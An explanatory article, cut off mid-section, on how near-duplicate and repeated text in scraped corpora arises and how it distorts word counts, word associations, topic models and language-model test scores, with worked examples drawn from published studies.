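# Near-duplicate text in scraped corpora: how it distorts NLP results and how alignment-based removal can delete legitimate content

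## What repeated text in a scraped corpus is and where it comes from

Near-duplicate text is text that matches other text in the same collection except for small differences, such as a date, a name or a scanning error. Collections gathered from the web contain a lot of it, along with exact copies. Dozens of newspapers print the same agency story, a shop puts the same copyright notice on every page of its website, and forum users quote earlier messages in their replies. A program that counts words in such a collection, or a statistical model trained on it, processes each repeated passage once for every copy. Many projects in natural language processing (NLP), the computer analysis of human language, therefore remove duplicates before analysing the text.

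Removing repeated text can also delete original writing. Jiang and Everts (2021), in *Making sense of electrical vehicle discussions using sentiment analysis*, compared business news about electric cars with posts from a forum for Tesla owners. They removed quoted text from the replies using sequence alignment, which matches two texts despite small differences. They found it very easy to count the same match twice and so delete a person's whole contribution.

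### The basic terms

A corpus is a body of text collected for study or for training a model. Pomikalek (2011), in *Removing Boilerplate and Duplicate Content from Web Corpora*, uses a broader definition from the linguists Kilgarriff and Grefenstette, "any collection of texts", which includes both the plays of Shakespeare and a set of ten billion web pages.

Programs measure a corpus in tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or, in language models, often pieces of words. "Unlocked", for example, might count as "un", "lock" and "ed". How text is split depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits it. Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, built a corpus of Armenian news and counted 4.15 tokens per word with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma model, but 1.48 with one they had trained on Armenian text. A rule that looks for repeated runs of 50 tokens would therefore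 require about 12 matching words with the first tokenizer and about 34 with the second.

Web corpora are built to be large because most expressions are rare. Pomikalek found the phrase "unbridled hedonism" 14 times in a corpus of 8.4 billion tokens. Fourteen extra copies of a page that uses the phrase once would double that count.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The sentence "The library closes at six on Monday" has seven words and therefore five 3-grams, starting with "the library closes" and "library closes at". When people use n-grams to compare documents they also call them shingles. The usual comparison is the Jaccard similarity: the number of n-grams two documents share, divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two together. With A and B for the two sets of n-grams,

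J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a second notice reads "The library closes at six on Friday". The two notices share four 3-grams, and each has one of its own, so the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. With 5-grams it falls to 2/4, or 0.5. A one-word change lowers the similarity much more in a short text than in a long one. Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word page alters five of its 496 5-grams, and the similarity stays at about 0.98.

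The two library notices are near-duplicates in the everyday sense, but the term has no universal definition, as Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection*. Some researchers accept only pairs that differ in details such as a timestamp or a visitor counter. Fröbe and colleagues, who work on search engines, accept any two pages that would give a searcher the same information for every reasonable query. Corpus builders mostly set a threshold on Jaccard similarity, commonly between 0.6 and 0.9.

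Boilerplate is text that a site or institution repeats on many pages, such as menus, headers and footers, copyright notices, and "Subscribe to our newsletter". Some text is hard to classify. Pomikalek gives the example of a news page that has one full article beside a summary of another, with a link. The summary is informative, but it's not what the page is about.

### The kinds of repetition

Whole pages recur for ordinary reasons. Universities keep their own copies of the internet standards or the Unix manuals, and companies copy a site onto several servers. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004), in *On the Evolution of Clusters of Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, describe both practices as sources of "mirrors", sites that duplicate one another page by page. A single site may also serve one page at many addresses. Google's *What is canonicalization* lists regional versions, mobile and desktop versions,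 category pages sorted in different ways, and demo sites accidentally left open to crawlers. Literary texts also recur in different versions. Schofield, Thompson and Mimno note in *Quantifying the Effects of Text Duplication on Semantic Models* that files of *Hamlet* differ in their line numbers, footnotes and publisher's details, and in the folio they follow.

Other pages are generated from a template, with a few fields changed each time. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) shows two advertisements for holiday flights, one from Halifax to Basel and one from Maui to Dubrovnik, that are nearly identical except for the places and months. Fetterly and colleagues found 201,869 storefront pages of a health-food retailer that differed only in the franchisee's name, and judged that a search engine needs only one of them. They judged differently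 about the near-identical download pages of Tucows, a software directory, because the field that changed was the name of the program, which is what visitors came for.

Boilerplate puts the same sentences on pages that otherwise have nothing in common. *The Pile* (2021) counts every 13-word run in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The most common runs were rows of dashes and asterisks. A stock instruction from forum software, telling visitors to select a forum, occurred about 180,000 times. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) lists "read more" and "edit source" among frequent n-grams.

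In forums and email, replies often repeat earlier messages. The reply button on the forum that Jiang and Everts scraped copies the message being answered into the new one, and some posters paste the old text in by hand. Email programs do much the same, so the last message of a thread may contain all the earlier ones. *EnronQA* (2025) built a test collection from the mailboxes of the energy company Enron. It first used near-duplicate matching at a Jaccard threshold of 0.9, which removed 289,303 emails and left 228,098, and then deleted every email that was contained in full in another. Some near-duplicates come from subscriptions, such as a weather service that sends the same message each day with a new forecast. Quotes may also differ from their source. In the four forums studied in *Community structure and interaction dynamics through the lens of quotes* (2016), users had altered the text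 of many quotes, sometimes to shorten it.

News agencies were selling the same stories to many newspapers long before the web. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how the copies came to differ. Agency staff edited a story, one of the Associated Press's hundred or so local bureaus might edit it again, and the newspaper cut it to fit the page. Scanning old newspapers then adds more errors. The practice continues online. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 were agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were other licensed material, 8 reproduced a press release and 1 was an aggregator's copy. The other 27 were false matches, all caused by shared boilerplate such as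 login pages and paywall notices. These proportions are approximate, because the labels were drafted with an AI assistant and two of the researchers checked some of them blind.

People also write the same words without copying anyone, especially common phrases such as "for the first time in years." In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, a study from Tencent, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) inspected repeated passages of different lengths. They found titles and common phrases among the short ones, while long ones were more often complete templates or large copied passages. Lee and colleagues relied on the same pattern when they set 50 tokens as the shortest match worth removing. They argue that two documents rarely express an idea in identical words unless one derives from the other or both quote a third. A long match is good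 evidence of copying, but it can't show which text came first or whether the copy was legitimate.

### What crawling and extraction add

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages, usually by following links from one to the next. Common Crawl publishes the pages it collects in periodic snapshots, and a page that stays online can appear in many of them. The 68 snapshots behind *CCAligned* (2019) held 169.4 billion documents. Keeping one version per address left about 29.6 billion, 83% fewer. Redirects also caused repeats within single snapshots. According to *Can Common Crawl reliably track persistent identifier (PID) use over time?* (2018), 34.9% of the pages retrieved in April 2014 were repeat visits to an address, but this problem had shrunk considerably by 2017. A repeat visit doesn't always yield a duplicate, since a page can change during the weeks a crawl takes.

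The next step, extraction, turns a web page's code into plain text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) explains that this code includes navigation bars and elements that visitors never see. Some corpora, including the widely used C4, took the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies, while others run a separate program to remove the boilerplate. *ReScraper* (2026) lists cookie notices, share buttons, login boxes, links to related articles and tag clouds among the items such a program should leave out. Any boilerplate that remains after extraction is repeated on every page of the site.

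Extraction can also hide a match or create a false one. Two addresses may show the same article with different menus, which make the pages less similar. Removing the menus helps only if the extractor keeps the right part of both pages. Fröbe and colleagues tested this on 186,819 pairs of pages whose code named the same preferred address, which suggests redundant content. With all text left in, about 15.6% of the pairs were identical. After extraction with Boilerpipe, 55% were identical and 26% had nothing in common. When the researchers checked pairs whose similarity scores differed sharply between the extracted and full text, the full-text score was nearly always correct. The amount of repetition measured in a corpus therefore depends partly on the extractor used.

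### Copies made by the collecting and copies made in the world

When a crawler fetches the same page in March and again in April, the corpus contains two records of one publication. The second record exists because of the crawler's timetable, and keeping it helps answer hardly any question about language or society. When thirty newspapers print the same wire story, thirty editors have chosen to run it and the readers of all thirty papers can see it. Researchers studying what the public read need all thirty copies, and deleting 29 of them would falsify the result. But researchers counting how many reporters confirmed an event need only one copy because, as Metales and colleagues observe, journalists treat reprints as a single source.

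For any repeated passage, researchers need to ask whether the collection process created the repetition and, if not, whether the repetition is part of what the study is meant to measure. The second question matters for quoted text in replies, for example. Someone who quotes a message in a reply does publish its words again, but a study of that person's opinions should not count the quoted words as their own.

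Wording alone seldom shows how a text came to be repeated, because a page fetched twice and an article printed twice can look identical. Web addresses, dates and outlet names help to tell them apart. The Armenian corpus of Arakelyan and colleagues records all of these for each article, with separate dates for publication and crawl. Keeping only one version per address removes copies from repeat visits, but it also discards earlier versions of pages that had changed.

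### How common repetition is, and in what unit

Any count of repetition needs a unit. Suppose two pages of 1,000 words share a passage of 300 and are otherwise different. They have 296 of 1,696 5-grams in common, a Jaccard similarity of 0.17, which is far below any usual threshold. They are different documents, and a search engine should list both, but the corpus still contains the same 300 words twice. Lowering the threshold until the pair counts as duplicates would be worse, because removing one page would delete 700 words that occur nowhere else. Paragraphs, lines and sentences are smaller units and easy to count, but counting them misses a match that begins in the middle of one paragraph and ends in the middle of the next. A passage, meaning any stretch of text wherever it starts and stops, is the most flexible unit but takes the most computation to search for.

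Lee and colleagues measured duplication in four corpora. One column below gives the share of training documents with a near-duplicate elsewhere in the training set, and the other gives the share of tokens in passages of at least 50 tokens that recur word for word.

| Corpus | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (360 million web documents) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (31 million news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
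| One Billion Word Benchmark (30 million news sentences) | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B (2.9 million English Wikipedia pages) | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The third corpus reverses the pattern because its documents are single sentences, 90% of them shorter than 50 tokens. The figures for C4 and RealNews describe what was left after earlier cleaning. C4's builders had removed repeated paragraphs, but a 61-word passage of advice on wedding decoration still appeared 61,036 times. RealNews's builders had dropped articles whose first 100 characters matched, a test that misses a copy if its dateline has changed.

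Schofield and colleagues counted 1,151 exact duplicates among the roughly 20,000 posts of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions from the 1990s on which researchers have tested many methods. A quarter of the remaining tokens were quotations from other posts. In a crawl of 150 million pages begun in November 2002, Fetterly and colleagues found that 29.2% were near-duplicates, counting only the pages beyond the first in each duplicate group (the set of all occurrences of the same text). Counting every page that resembled another gives 38%. The 18.9% that Metales and colleagues report also includes every article in each group. Keeping one article per group would remove 12.7% of the sample, so the counting method alone can make one percentage about half again as large as another.

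Recent crawls contain much more repetition before cleaning. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, the developers started with 38.7 billion filtered web documents. Exact matching reduced these to 12.8 billion, and near-duplicate matching reduced them to 9.8 billion. Removing repeated passages then cut the remaining text by 14%. A corpus contains less repetition before cleaning if its crawl revisits the same pages less often. In the Armenian news collection, exact matching removed 6.5% of the documents and near-duplicate matching removed 16.9% of the rest. Arakelyan and colleagues set their similarity threshold near 0.72 because reprinted news often scores below the customary 0.8.

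Removing near-duplicate documents from a corpus still leaves a lot of repeated text. Wang and colleagues split a web corpus into lines after this kind of removal and found that lines occurring only once made up 54.2% of the text by length. When they split it into sentences instead, the share was 42.9%. Lines occurring more than 20 times made up 11.1% of the text, and samples of these were mostly templates, navigation, licence statements and advertisements. Lines occurring two to four times made up another 21.8%. Samples of these were mixed and included ordinary paragraphs, reasonable quotations and text carried over from one version of a document to the next.

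## Estimating how repetition distorts word counts, word associations and topic models

Repetition does its simplest damage to word counts, where arithmetic is enough to estimate the harm. Suppose a term occurs 100 times in a corpus of a million words. The crawl then brings in 2,000 more pages, each consisting of the same 50-word notice, which contains the term twice. The notices add 100,000 words and 4,000 occurrences of the term, so its rate becomes

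(100 + 4,000) / (1,000,000 + 100,000) = 0.003727

or about 3,727 per million instead of 100. A single copy of the notice would have raised the rate only to 102.

The same notice affects other words differently. A word that doesn't appear in it becomes 9% rarer, because its count stays the same while the corpus grows by a tenth. The rate of "the" might not change. If it makes up 6% of the corpus and three of the notice's 50 words, its rate is 6% before and after. The share of repeated text in a corpus is therefore a poor guide to the error in any particular count, and researchers have to check whether the repeated passages contain the words they are studying. Counting the pages that contain a word, instead of its occurrences, doesn't solve the problem, because the notice adds 2,000 pages to the term's total.

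In *Know thy corpus!*, Sharoff (2020) looked for words with inflated counts in ukWac, a corpus of British websites. One of the most inflated was "nigritude", because web developers had competed in 2004 to top Google's results for the nonsense phrase "nigritude ultramarine", and many of their pages were still online during the 2005 crawl. "Search" and "language" ranked high partly because of boilerplate that the cleaning had missed, and "cancer" because the *International Journal of Cancer* appeared repeatedly in bibliographies.

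To correct such counts, Sharoff estimates a word's typical rate among the texts that contain it, and how much that rate usually varies. Any text far above the typical rate has its count capped:

rᵢ = min(cᵢ, nᵢ × (typical rate + k × spread))

Here cᵢ is the word's count in text i, nᵢ is the length of the text, and k sets how strict the cap is. For "library", which programming manuals repeat constantly, the cap lowered the total by 26%, from 375,084 to 277,385. The method suits what the linguist Adam Kilgarriff called the "whelk" problem, in which a text about whelks uses the word in nearly every sentence. It can miss a notice that appears on thousands of longer pages, because each page uses the notice's words only once or twice and stays under the cap.

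### How repetition overstates certainty

Copies also make a result look more certain than it is. Statistical tests usually assume that every document is a separate piece of evidence, and a copy isn't. For n documents that fall into groups of m related texts, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

where r is the correlation between the measurements for two texts in the same group. If the texts in a group are exact copies, r is 1. If they are no more alike than texts from different groups, r is 0 and the effective size is simply n.

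If a corpus of 1,000 documents consists of 200 texts that each appear five times, its effective size is 1,000 / (1 + 4) = 200. If half the texts favour some policy, the standard error of that proportion p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 3.5 percentage points for n = 200. A researcher who didn't notice the copying would use n = 1,000 and get 1.6 points.

The difference can change a conclusion. Suppose 55% of the documents favoured the policy. If opinion were evenly split, a gap at least that large would arise by chance in about one in 600 samples of 1,000 independent documents. With 200 independent documents, it would arise in about one in six samples, which is too often to conclude that a majority favoured the policy.

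The value of r depends on what the researcher measures. Thirty newspapers' versions of one agency story will almost always have the same topic, so r is close to 1 in a study of topics. Their headlines may differ a good deal, so r is lower in a study of headlines. If r were 0.5 in the example above, the effective sample size would be 333 and the standard error 2.7 points.

The formula assumes groups of equal size, which is rare on the web. Suppose the 1,000 documents still contain 200 distinct texts, but one text appears 801 times and the other 199 appear once each. For exact copies, the effective size is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squared group sizes, or 1,000² / (801² + 199), which is about 1.6. Equal copying overstates certainty without changing an estimated proportion, but uneven copying also distorts the proportion, because the opinion in one text now accounts for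 80% of the result. Researchers who don't know r can still get a fair standard error by resampling whole duplicate groups instead of single documents.

### How copies create false associations

Many methods treat two words as related if they occur together more often than chance predicts. A common measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where p(x) and p(y) are the shares of texts that contain each word, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both. A PMI of 0 means that the words occur together exactly as often as they would by chance.

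In a hypothetical set of 1,000 clinical notes, one per patient, 50 mention breast cancer, 20 mention glaucoma and one mentions both. The number expected to mention both by chance is 50 × 20 / 1,000 = 1, so the PMI is 0. If the patient with both illnesses instead had 100 notes, because staff pasted the old note into the new one at every visit, 149 of the 1,099 notes would mention breast cancer, 119 would mention glaucoma and 100 would mention both. The number expected by chance would be 16, and the PMI would rise to 2.6, even though only one patient has both illnesses. If every patient had 100 copied notes, the PMI would stay at 0 because all the counts would grow by the same factor.

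Real records showed a very similar effect. In *Redundancy-Aware Topic Modeling for Patient Record Notes*, Cohen, Aviram and colleagues (2014) found "eye" and "glaucoma" among the top words of a topic that a topic model had built around breast cancer. They traced this to a very small number of patients who had both illnesses and unusually many notes.

Three of the same researchers had already measured how copying affects word associations. In *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora*, Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad (2013) studied 8,557 notes on 1,247 patients with chronic kidney disease at New York-Presbyterian Hospital. When they aligned pairs of notes, an average of 29% of the words matched if both notes were about the same patient, and 2.9% if they were about different patients. Because all the patients had the same disease, the researchers attribute most of the difference to copying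 and pasting. Copying also changed the frequency distribution: more medical concepts occurred four to eight times than once, whereas in ordinary text more terms occur once than any other number of times.

The researchers then searched for collocations, word sequences such as "heart attack" that occur together more often than chance predicts. Collocations help to find terms that medical dictionaries lack, like "hip rplc" for a hip replacement. Using PMI, the researchers found 15,814 collocations in the full set of notes and 2,527 in a smaller set that contained only each patient's last note. Many of the additional ones were worthless. In the full set, 36% of collocations came from three patients or fewer, compared with 1% in the last notes according to the paper's tables (6% in its text). Of the 20 highest-ranked collocations in the full set, 17 occurred only in one patient's chain of copied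 notes. A note signed by a nurse practitioner, "John Doe NP", occurred five times, and "Doe NP" scored as a strong collocation.

Copying also hid collocations. With true mutual information, a related measure, the full set yielded nearly three times as many collocations as the last notes, but these included only 54% of the ones found in the last notes.

The full set was about seven times as large as the other, which might explain part of this. Cohen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 1,300 articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, where they could control the copying. Doubling or tripling every article did not change the PMI list. When they included each article a random number of times, from one to five, the list grew from about 2,500 collocations to about 17,000, and the average number of documents supporting each collocation fell from 9.7 to 2.8. The larger corpus contained no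 new writing, so the added collocations could only have come from uneven copying.

To reduce repetition in the patient notes, the researchers also built a third set one note at a time, leaving out any note that shared more than a quarter of its fingerprints (short strings sampled from each line) with a note already in the set. This kept 3,970 notes, over three times as many as the set of last notes. Only about 6% of the collocations came from three patients or fewer. The researchers acknowledge that dropping whole notes loses whatever was new in them.

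### Reprinted advertisements and word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, computed so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Like PMI, it depends on which words appear near each other, so repeated passages can skew it in the same way.

In *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language*, Park and Cordell (2025) used embeddings to compare the words "slave" and "servant" in seven American newspapers from 1850 to 1865, four of them Southern and pro-slavery and three anti-slavery. Both words could refer to enslaved people. Businesses might pay for an advertisement to run for months, and printers kept the type set from one issue to the next. An advertisement that mentioned a servant could therefore enter the corpus day after day, and the embedding would associate "servant" with the advertisement's other words.

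To prevent this, Park and Cordell extracted the lines around each use of the two words. They treated extracts as reprints if they shared more than three 5-grams, and kept only the first. The test tolerates scanning errors. It matched January and May 1856 printings of a notice in the Richmond *Daily Dispatch*, although the software had misread "furnish" as "famish" in one of them. Park and Cordell describe the notice as an advertisement for the sale of a servant, but its surviving words, which include "child", "half price", "travel" and "pass", read more like a list of railway fares. In either case, months of reprinting would have made "servant" more strongly associated with "half" and "price".

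The cleaning removed 13,533 extracts for "servant" and 23,089 for "slave". The paper gives these as 0.68% and 0.88% of the data, which can't be right. If 13,533 were 0.68% of the extracts, there would be about two million in total, but the *National Era*, one of the seven newspapers, supplied only 1,987. The figures make sense as the fractions that remained, 0.68 and 0.88. In that case, about a third of the "servant" extracts and about an eighth of the "slave" extracts were reprints, so repetition would have affected the "servant" data much more.

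After the cleaning, "servant" was close to domestic words such as "cook", "linen" and "apron" in the Southern newspapers, and to religious words in the anti-slavery ones. Park and Cordell's study gives good reason to expect a skew from the advertisements, but it doesn't measure one because they didn't train a second embedding on the uncleaned extracts.

Matching 5-grams also leaves shorter formulas in place. "Obedient" and "respectfully" were still among the words closest to "servant" in three of the newspapers. Park and Cordell interpret them as part of a stereotype of deference, but "your obedient servant" was also a standard way to end a letter, and editors printed many letters. The writers weren't copying one another, so no deduplication program would remove the phrase, and a researcher has to recognise it by reading the passages.

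### How topic models represent repeated text

A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a corpus into themes that are not specified in advance. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most widely used kind, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and a document is a mixture of topics. LDA treats each word in a document as the result of two random draws, first of a topic from the document's mixture and then of a word from that topic. The program takes only the words as input and searches for the topics and mixtures that best account for them. In the kidney patients' notes, one topic had "pulmonary", "chest", "lung" and "cough" among its most probable words.

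Latent semantic analysis (LSA) is an older method. It starts from a table C with a row for each of M documents and a column for each of V words. Each cell records how often the word occurs in the document, with more weight for words that few documents contain. LSA then approximates the table as a product of two much smaller ones,

C ≈ W Aᵀ

where W describes each document by K numbers and A describes each word by K numbers. The K dimensions, called components, play roughly the part that topics play in LDA. Schofield and colleagues point out that LDA also amounts to a factorisation of this kind, with the restriction that no number may be negative.

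In both methods the user fixes the number of topics or components, K, in advance, often at around 100, and the program looks for the best overall fit. Copies of a document are identical rows in the table, so an error in describing that document counts once for every copy. With enough copies, the best overall fit uses a whole topic or component to describe only the repeated document, which leaves fewer for the rest of the corpus.

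LDA's two-step process also does not account for copying, as Cohen, Aviram and colleagues explain. If an improbable word occurs once in a note and staff paste that note into 50 others, the model treats the 51 occurrences as separate draws and overestimates the word's probability in the topic. The program may also assign the same word to different topics in different copies of one passage.

### What happened when researchers added copies to clean news

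To test how serious these effects are, Schofield and colleagues took 30,000 *New York Times* articles and 30,000 Spanish-language Reuters reports and first removed nearly all the repetition. Where documents shared more than 70% of their words, they kept only the longest. They also deleted every 7-gram that appeared in more than ten documents. This left 25,000 documents from each source, from which they also drew smaller sets of 2,500.

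They then put repetition back in controlled amounts. In some corpora they chose between 0.1% and 10% of the documents and included two, four or eight copies of each. In others they repeated one document up to thousands of times. To imitate page headers and other templates, they also began some documents with the same text, which was either another article from the same source or the first 100 words of "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as filler. They trained models with 5 to 320 topics on the resulting corpora.

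Their main measure for LDA was perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 500 means that predicting each word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 500 equally likely words, so lower is better. As the number of copies rose, perplexity fell sharply for the copied documents and rose only slightly for the others. The rise was negligible when fewer than 10% of the documents had copies. With a single repeated document in a set of 2,500, the fit to the other documents stayed about the same until there were 4,096 copies, more than the number of other documents. LSA behaved similarly. Perplexity on new articles kept out of the training set didn't generally get worse either.

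They also measured how concentrated each document's topics were, using entropy:

H = −Σ θₖ log θₖ

where θₖ is the share of topic k in the document. A document with only one topic has an entropy of 0, and an even mixture of many topics has a high one. Copied documents became more concentrated as their copies multiplied, which is what one would expect if particular topics had come to describe them. The entropy of the other documents hardly changed, except when one repeated document made up most of the corpus.

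Repetition did more damage to the most probable words of each topic, which are what most users of a topic model read. In models with 80 topics, words from the copied documents filled a substantial part of these lists when many different documents were copied, but stayed within a few topics when only one was. The table gives the average number of topics in which the mock Latin words were prominent, which shows how well a model can isolate a repeated text.

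| Documents with the Latin opening | 20 topics | 80 topics | 320 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.78 | 3 |

Even when a tenth of the documents began with the Latin text, it took up only three of the 320 topics. These topics were entirely Latin, so a user could easily recognise and ignore them.

Mock Latin is easy to isolate because it shares almost no words with the news. An opening taken from another article was harder to isolate, particularly when it was rare. With 20 topics, the documents that carried it had more mixed topics when they made up 0.1% of the corpus than when they made up a larger share. The researchers suggest that the model had too few examples to fit the combination well. With only five topics, perplexity rose clearly as more documents received a template, but this effect disappeared in models with more topics.

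### When deletion is worth the trouble

Schofield and colleagues conclude that researchers often don't need to remove every duplicate before fitting a topic model. They recommend training an LDA model with slightly more topics than the study needs and inspecting it. If the repeated text is confined to one or two topics, the researcher can ignore those topics and leave the corpus unchanged. If it has spread across several topics, or resembles the subject of the study, it is worth removing. For LSA, the number of different repeated texts matters more than the number of copies of each, so they advise searching broadly for near-duplicates rather than trying to find every exact copy.

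Inspecting a topic model for the effects of repeated text has to involve reading the topics. Common scores of topic quality measure whether a topic's top words belong together, and the words of a single document usually do. Schofield and colleagues warn that these scores may therefore improve when a topic comes to describe only one repeated text.

The patient notes show the limits of this tolerance. When Cohen and colleagues trained LDA on all 8,557 notes, it fit notes from other patients no better than when they used the 1,247 last notes alone, although more text normally improves a topic model. The 3,970 notes left by their fingerprinting method gave a better fit than either. Their newspaper experiment, which ruled out differences in content, gave a similar result. Doubling or tripling all 1,300 articles made the fit slightly worse. When the number of copies varied from one to five per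 article, models with up to 100 topics predicted new articles only about as well as those trained on 600 articles without copies.

These findings seem to contradict the news experiments, but the amounts of copying were very different. Schofield and colleagues copied at most a tenth of their documents. In the *Wall Street Journal* test, most of the 1,300 articles had copies, too many for a 100-topic model to have a separate topic for each. The patient records were similar, since each of hundreds of patients had their own chain of pasted text. The absorption Schofield and colleagues describe requires many topics relative to the number of different repeated texts. A forum with one standard footer is likely to meet that condition, but an archive of email threads, in which every conversation repeats its own earlier messages, probably won't.

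In 2014, Cohen and colleagues compared two ways of cleaning the patient notes. Deleting only the copied words improved the topic model's fit a little. Deleting redundant notes entirely improved it more, even though only 40% of the notes remained. Removing pasted passages from a note takes away part of its context, so the model identifies its topics less accurately. A version of LDA designed to allow for copying did better than both methods without deleting anything.

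Researchers can also remove copies before looking for themes, then restore the copies to measure how common the themes are. *VisTopics* (2025) does this with captions of images and video. It removes repeated captions before fitting LDA so that they don't dominate the topics, then gives each removed caption the topic mixture of the most similar remaining caption and includes it in the totals. This is suitable only if the copies belong in the totals, and copies created by the collecting software rarely do.

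## Estimating how repetition distorts language models and their test scores

Repetition affects language models and their test scores in two separate ways. A model learns passages that occur many times in its training data at the expense of other text. If passages from the training data also occur in the test data, the score partly measures what the model has memorized. This train-test overlap can exist even if no document occurs twice within the training data.

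Repetition in training tends to lower a model's test score by making the model worse at predicting new text, while overlap between training and test data usually inflates the score. If the score falls after a developer removes duplicates, the model may have got worse, or the earlier score may have been too high.

### Splitting a test set by overlap

Developers often measure a language model by its perplexity on text they kept out of training. The model gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

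perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

The quantity in brackets is the cross-entropy, or loss, which many studies report instead of perplexity. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. If the model had memorised the sentence and gave every token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be about 1.1.

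Researchers can measure how much overlap affects a score by searching the training data for each test item and computing perplexity separately for items with and without a match. Lee and colleagues did this in 2021, counting near-duplicate documents as matches. They found matches in the training data for 4.6% of C4's validation examples (examples that developers set aside to check a model), 14.4% of RealNews's, 4.9% of the One Billion Word Benchmark's, and 0.7% of Wiki-40B's. The much-repeated passage of wedding advice from C4's training set also appeared 61 times in its validation set.

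As with repetition inside a corpus, the result depends on the unit of text counted. Only 1.4% of the tokens in C4's validation set and 3.4% of those in RealNews's belonged to runs of 50 tokens that also appeared word for word in the training data.

Lee and colleagues then split the validation sets of three existing models: Transformer-XL, trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, and two versions of GROVER, trained on RealNews.

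| Model | Whole set | Items with a near-duplicate in training | Items without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
| GROVER-Base | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 |
| GROVER-XL | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

Transformer-XL's perplexity on the duplicated items was less than half its perplexity on the unique ones. Because few items had duplicates, including them lowered the overall perplexity by only about 8%, from 23.58 on the unique items alone to 21.77. For the GROVER models, the reductions were 2% and 3%.

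Memorization may not explain the whole gap between the two groups. Text that has near-duplicates is often formulaic, so it might be easy to predict even for a model that hasn't seen the copies. Lee and colleagues also ran a fairer test, which kept the items the same and changed the training data. They trained new models on C4 with and without its duplicates. The small models had about the same perplexity on validation items without a match, whichever version they were trained on. On items with a match, the models trained on deduplicated data had clearly higher perplexity. Since both kinds of model were tested on the same items, the difference can't be due to the items being easy.

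### Separating inflation from the cost of losing data

Retraining without the overlapping items also removes data, which can weaken a model for reasons unrelated to memorization. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed an audit to separate these two effects. They studied learned metrics, which are programs that grade image captions after training on captions that people have scored. Researchers judge these metrics by how well their scores agree with people's on other captions.

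The audit covered Polaris, Nebula and Spica, three collections of human caption ratings that share some source images. Each sample is one person's rating of one caption for one image. Spica's training set contained 68.4% of the samples in Polaris's test set, nearly always with identical ratings. The overlap is only 32% when counted by image-caption pair, because the shared pairs had more ratings each than the others.

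Zhang and colleagues trained a metric called Pearl on Spica's published training set and on a version 13.7% smaller, which left out every sample that occurred in a test set. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the metric agreed with people's scores. Tau checks whether the metric ranks each pair of captions that people scored differently in the same order as people did. They multiplied tau by 100, so one point is 0.01.

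On the duplicated part of Polaris's test set, the published training data gave Pearl an advantage of 6.45 points. On test samples whose images Pearl had never seen, the advantage was 1.20 points. Memory of those samples can't explain the 1.20 points, so Zhang and colleagues treat them as the ordinary cost of losing data and subtract them:

inflation = gain on duplicated samples − gain on unseen images

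This gives about 5.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 6.4.

To test whether the amount of training data could explain the result, the researchers made a matched control set. They kept the duplicates and removed the same number of other samples, which had similar scores and numbers of ratings but appeared in no test set. Training on this set kept the full advantage over training on the deduplicated set for duplicated samples, but gave no advantage on unseen images. The inflation estimated from this comparison was 7.2 points.

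The gap on duplicated samples also grew during training, from 2.5 points after one pass through the data to 10.4 points after further passes. On Composite, an older test set with almost no overlap, the gap stayed between 0.5 and 1.1 points throughout. Zhang and colleagues say this evidence supports memorisation but does not prove it, because the comparison was not a randomised experiment.

Another metric, DENEB, gained only an estimated 0.3 points from its duplicates, with an interval that included zero, although its training set contained half of Polaris's test samples. One likely reason is that Nebula, which DENEB trains on, stores each caption once with its average score, while Spica, which Pearl trains on, stores a separate entry for every rating. Each duplicated caption therefore appeared an average of 6.4 times per pass in Pearl's training. The type of model also mattered. A simple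 linear model gained 2.1 points from Spica's duplicates, and a small neural network gained 8.4. The overlap rate therefore can't be used to estimate score inflation without testing the particular model.

These results are for exact copies, which have the same image, the same caption and usually the same ratings. When the researchers also counted near-duplicates, the large overlap shares rose by less than one percentage point, so the collections had few near-duplicates to test.

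### When overlap also helps on other test items

Subtracting the gain on unseen items is safe only if the overlap doesn't help the model with those items. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested how far the help extends by adding up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems with written solutions, to the training data of small language models. The models solved almost none of the problems with ten copies or fewer, but their scores jumped close to the maximum with about 100.

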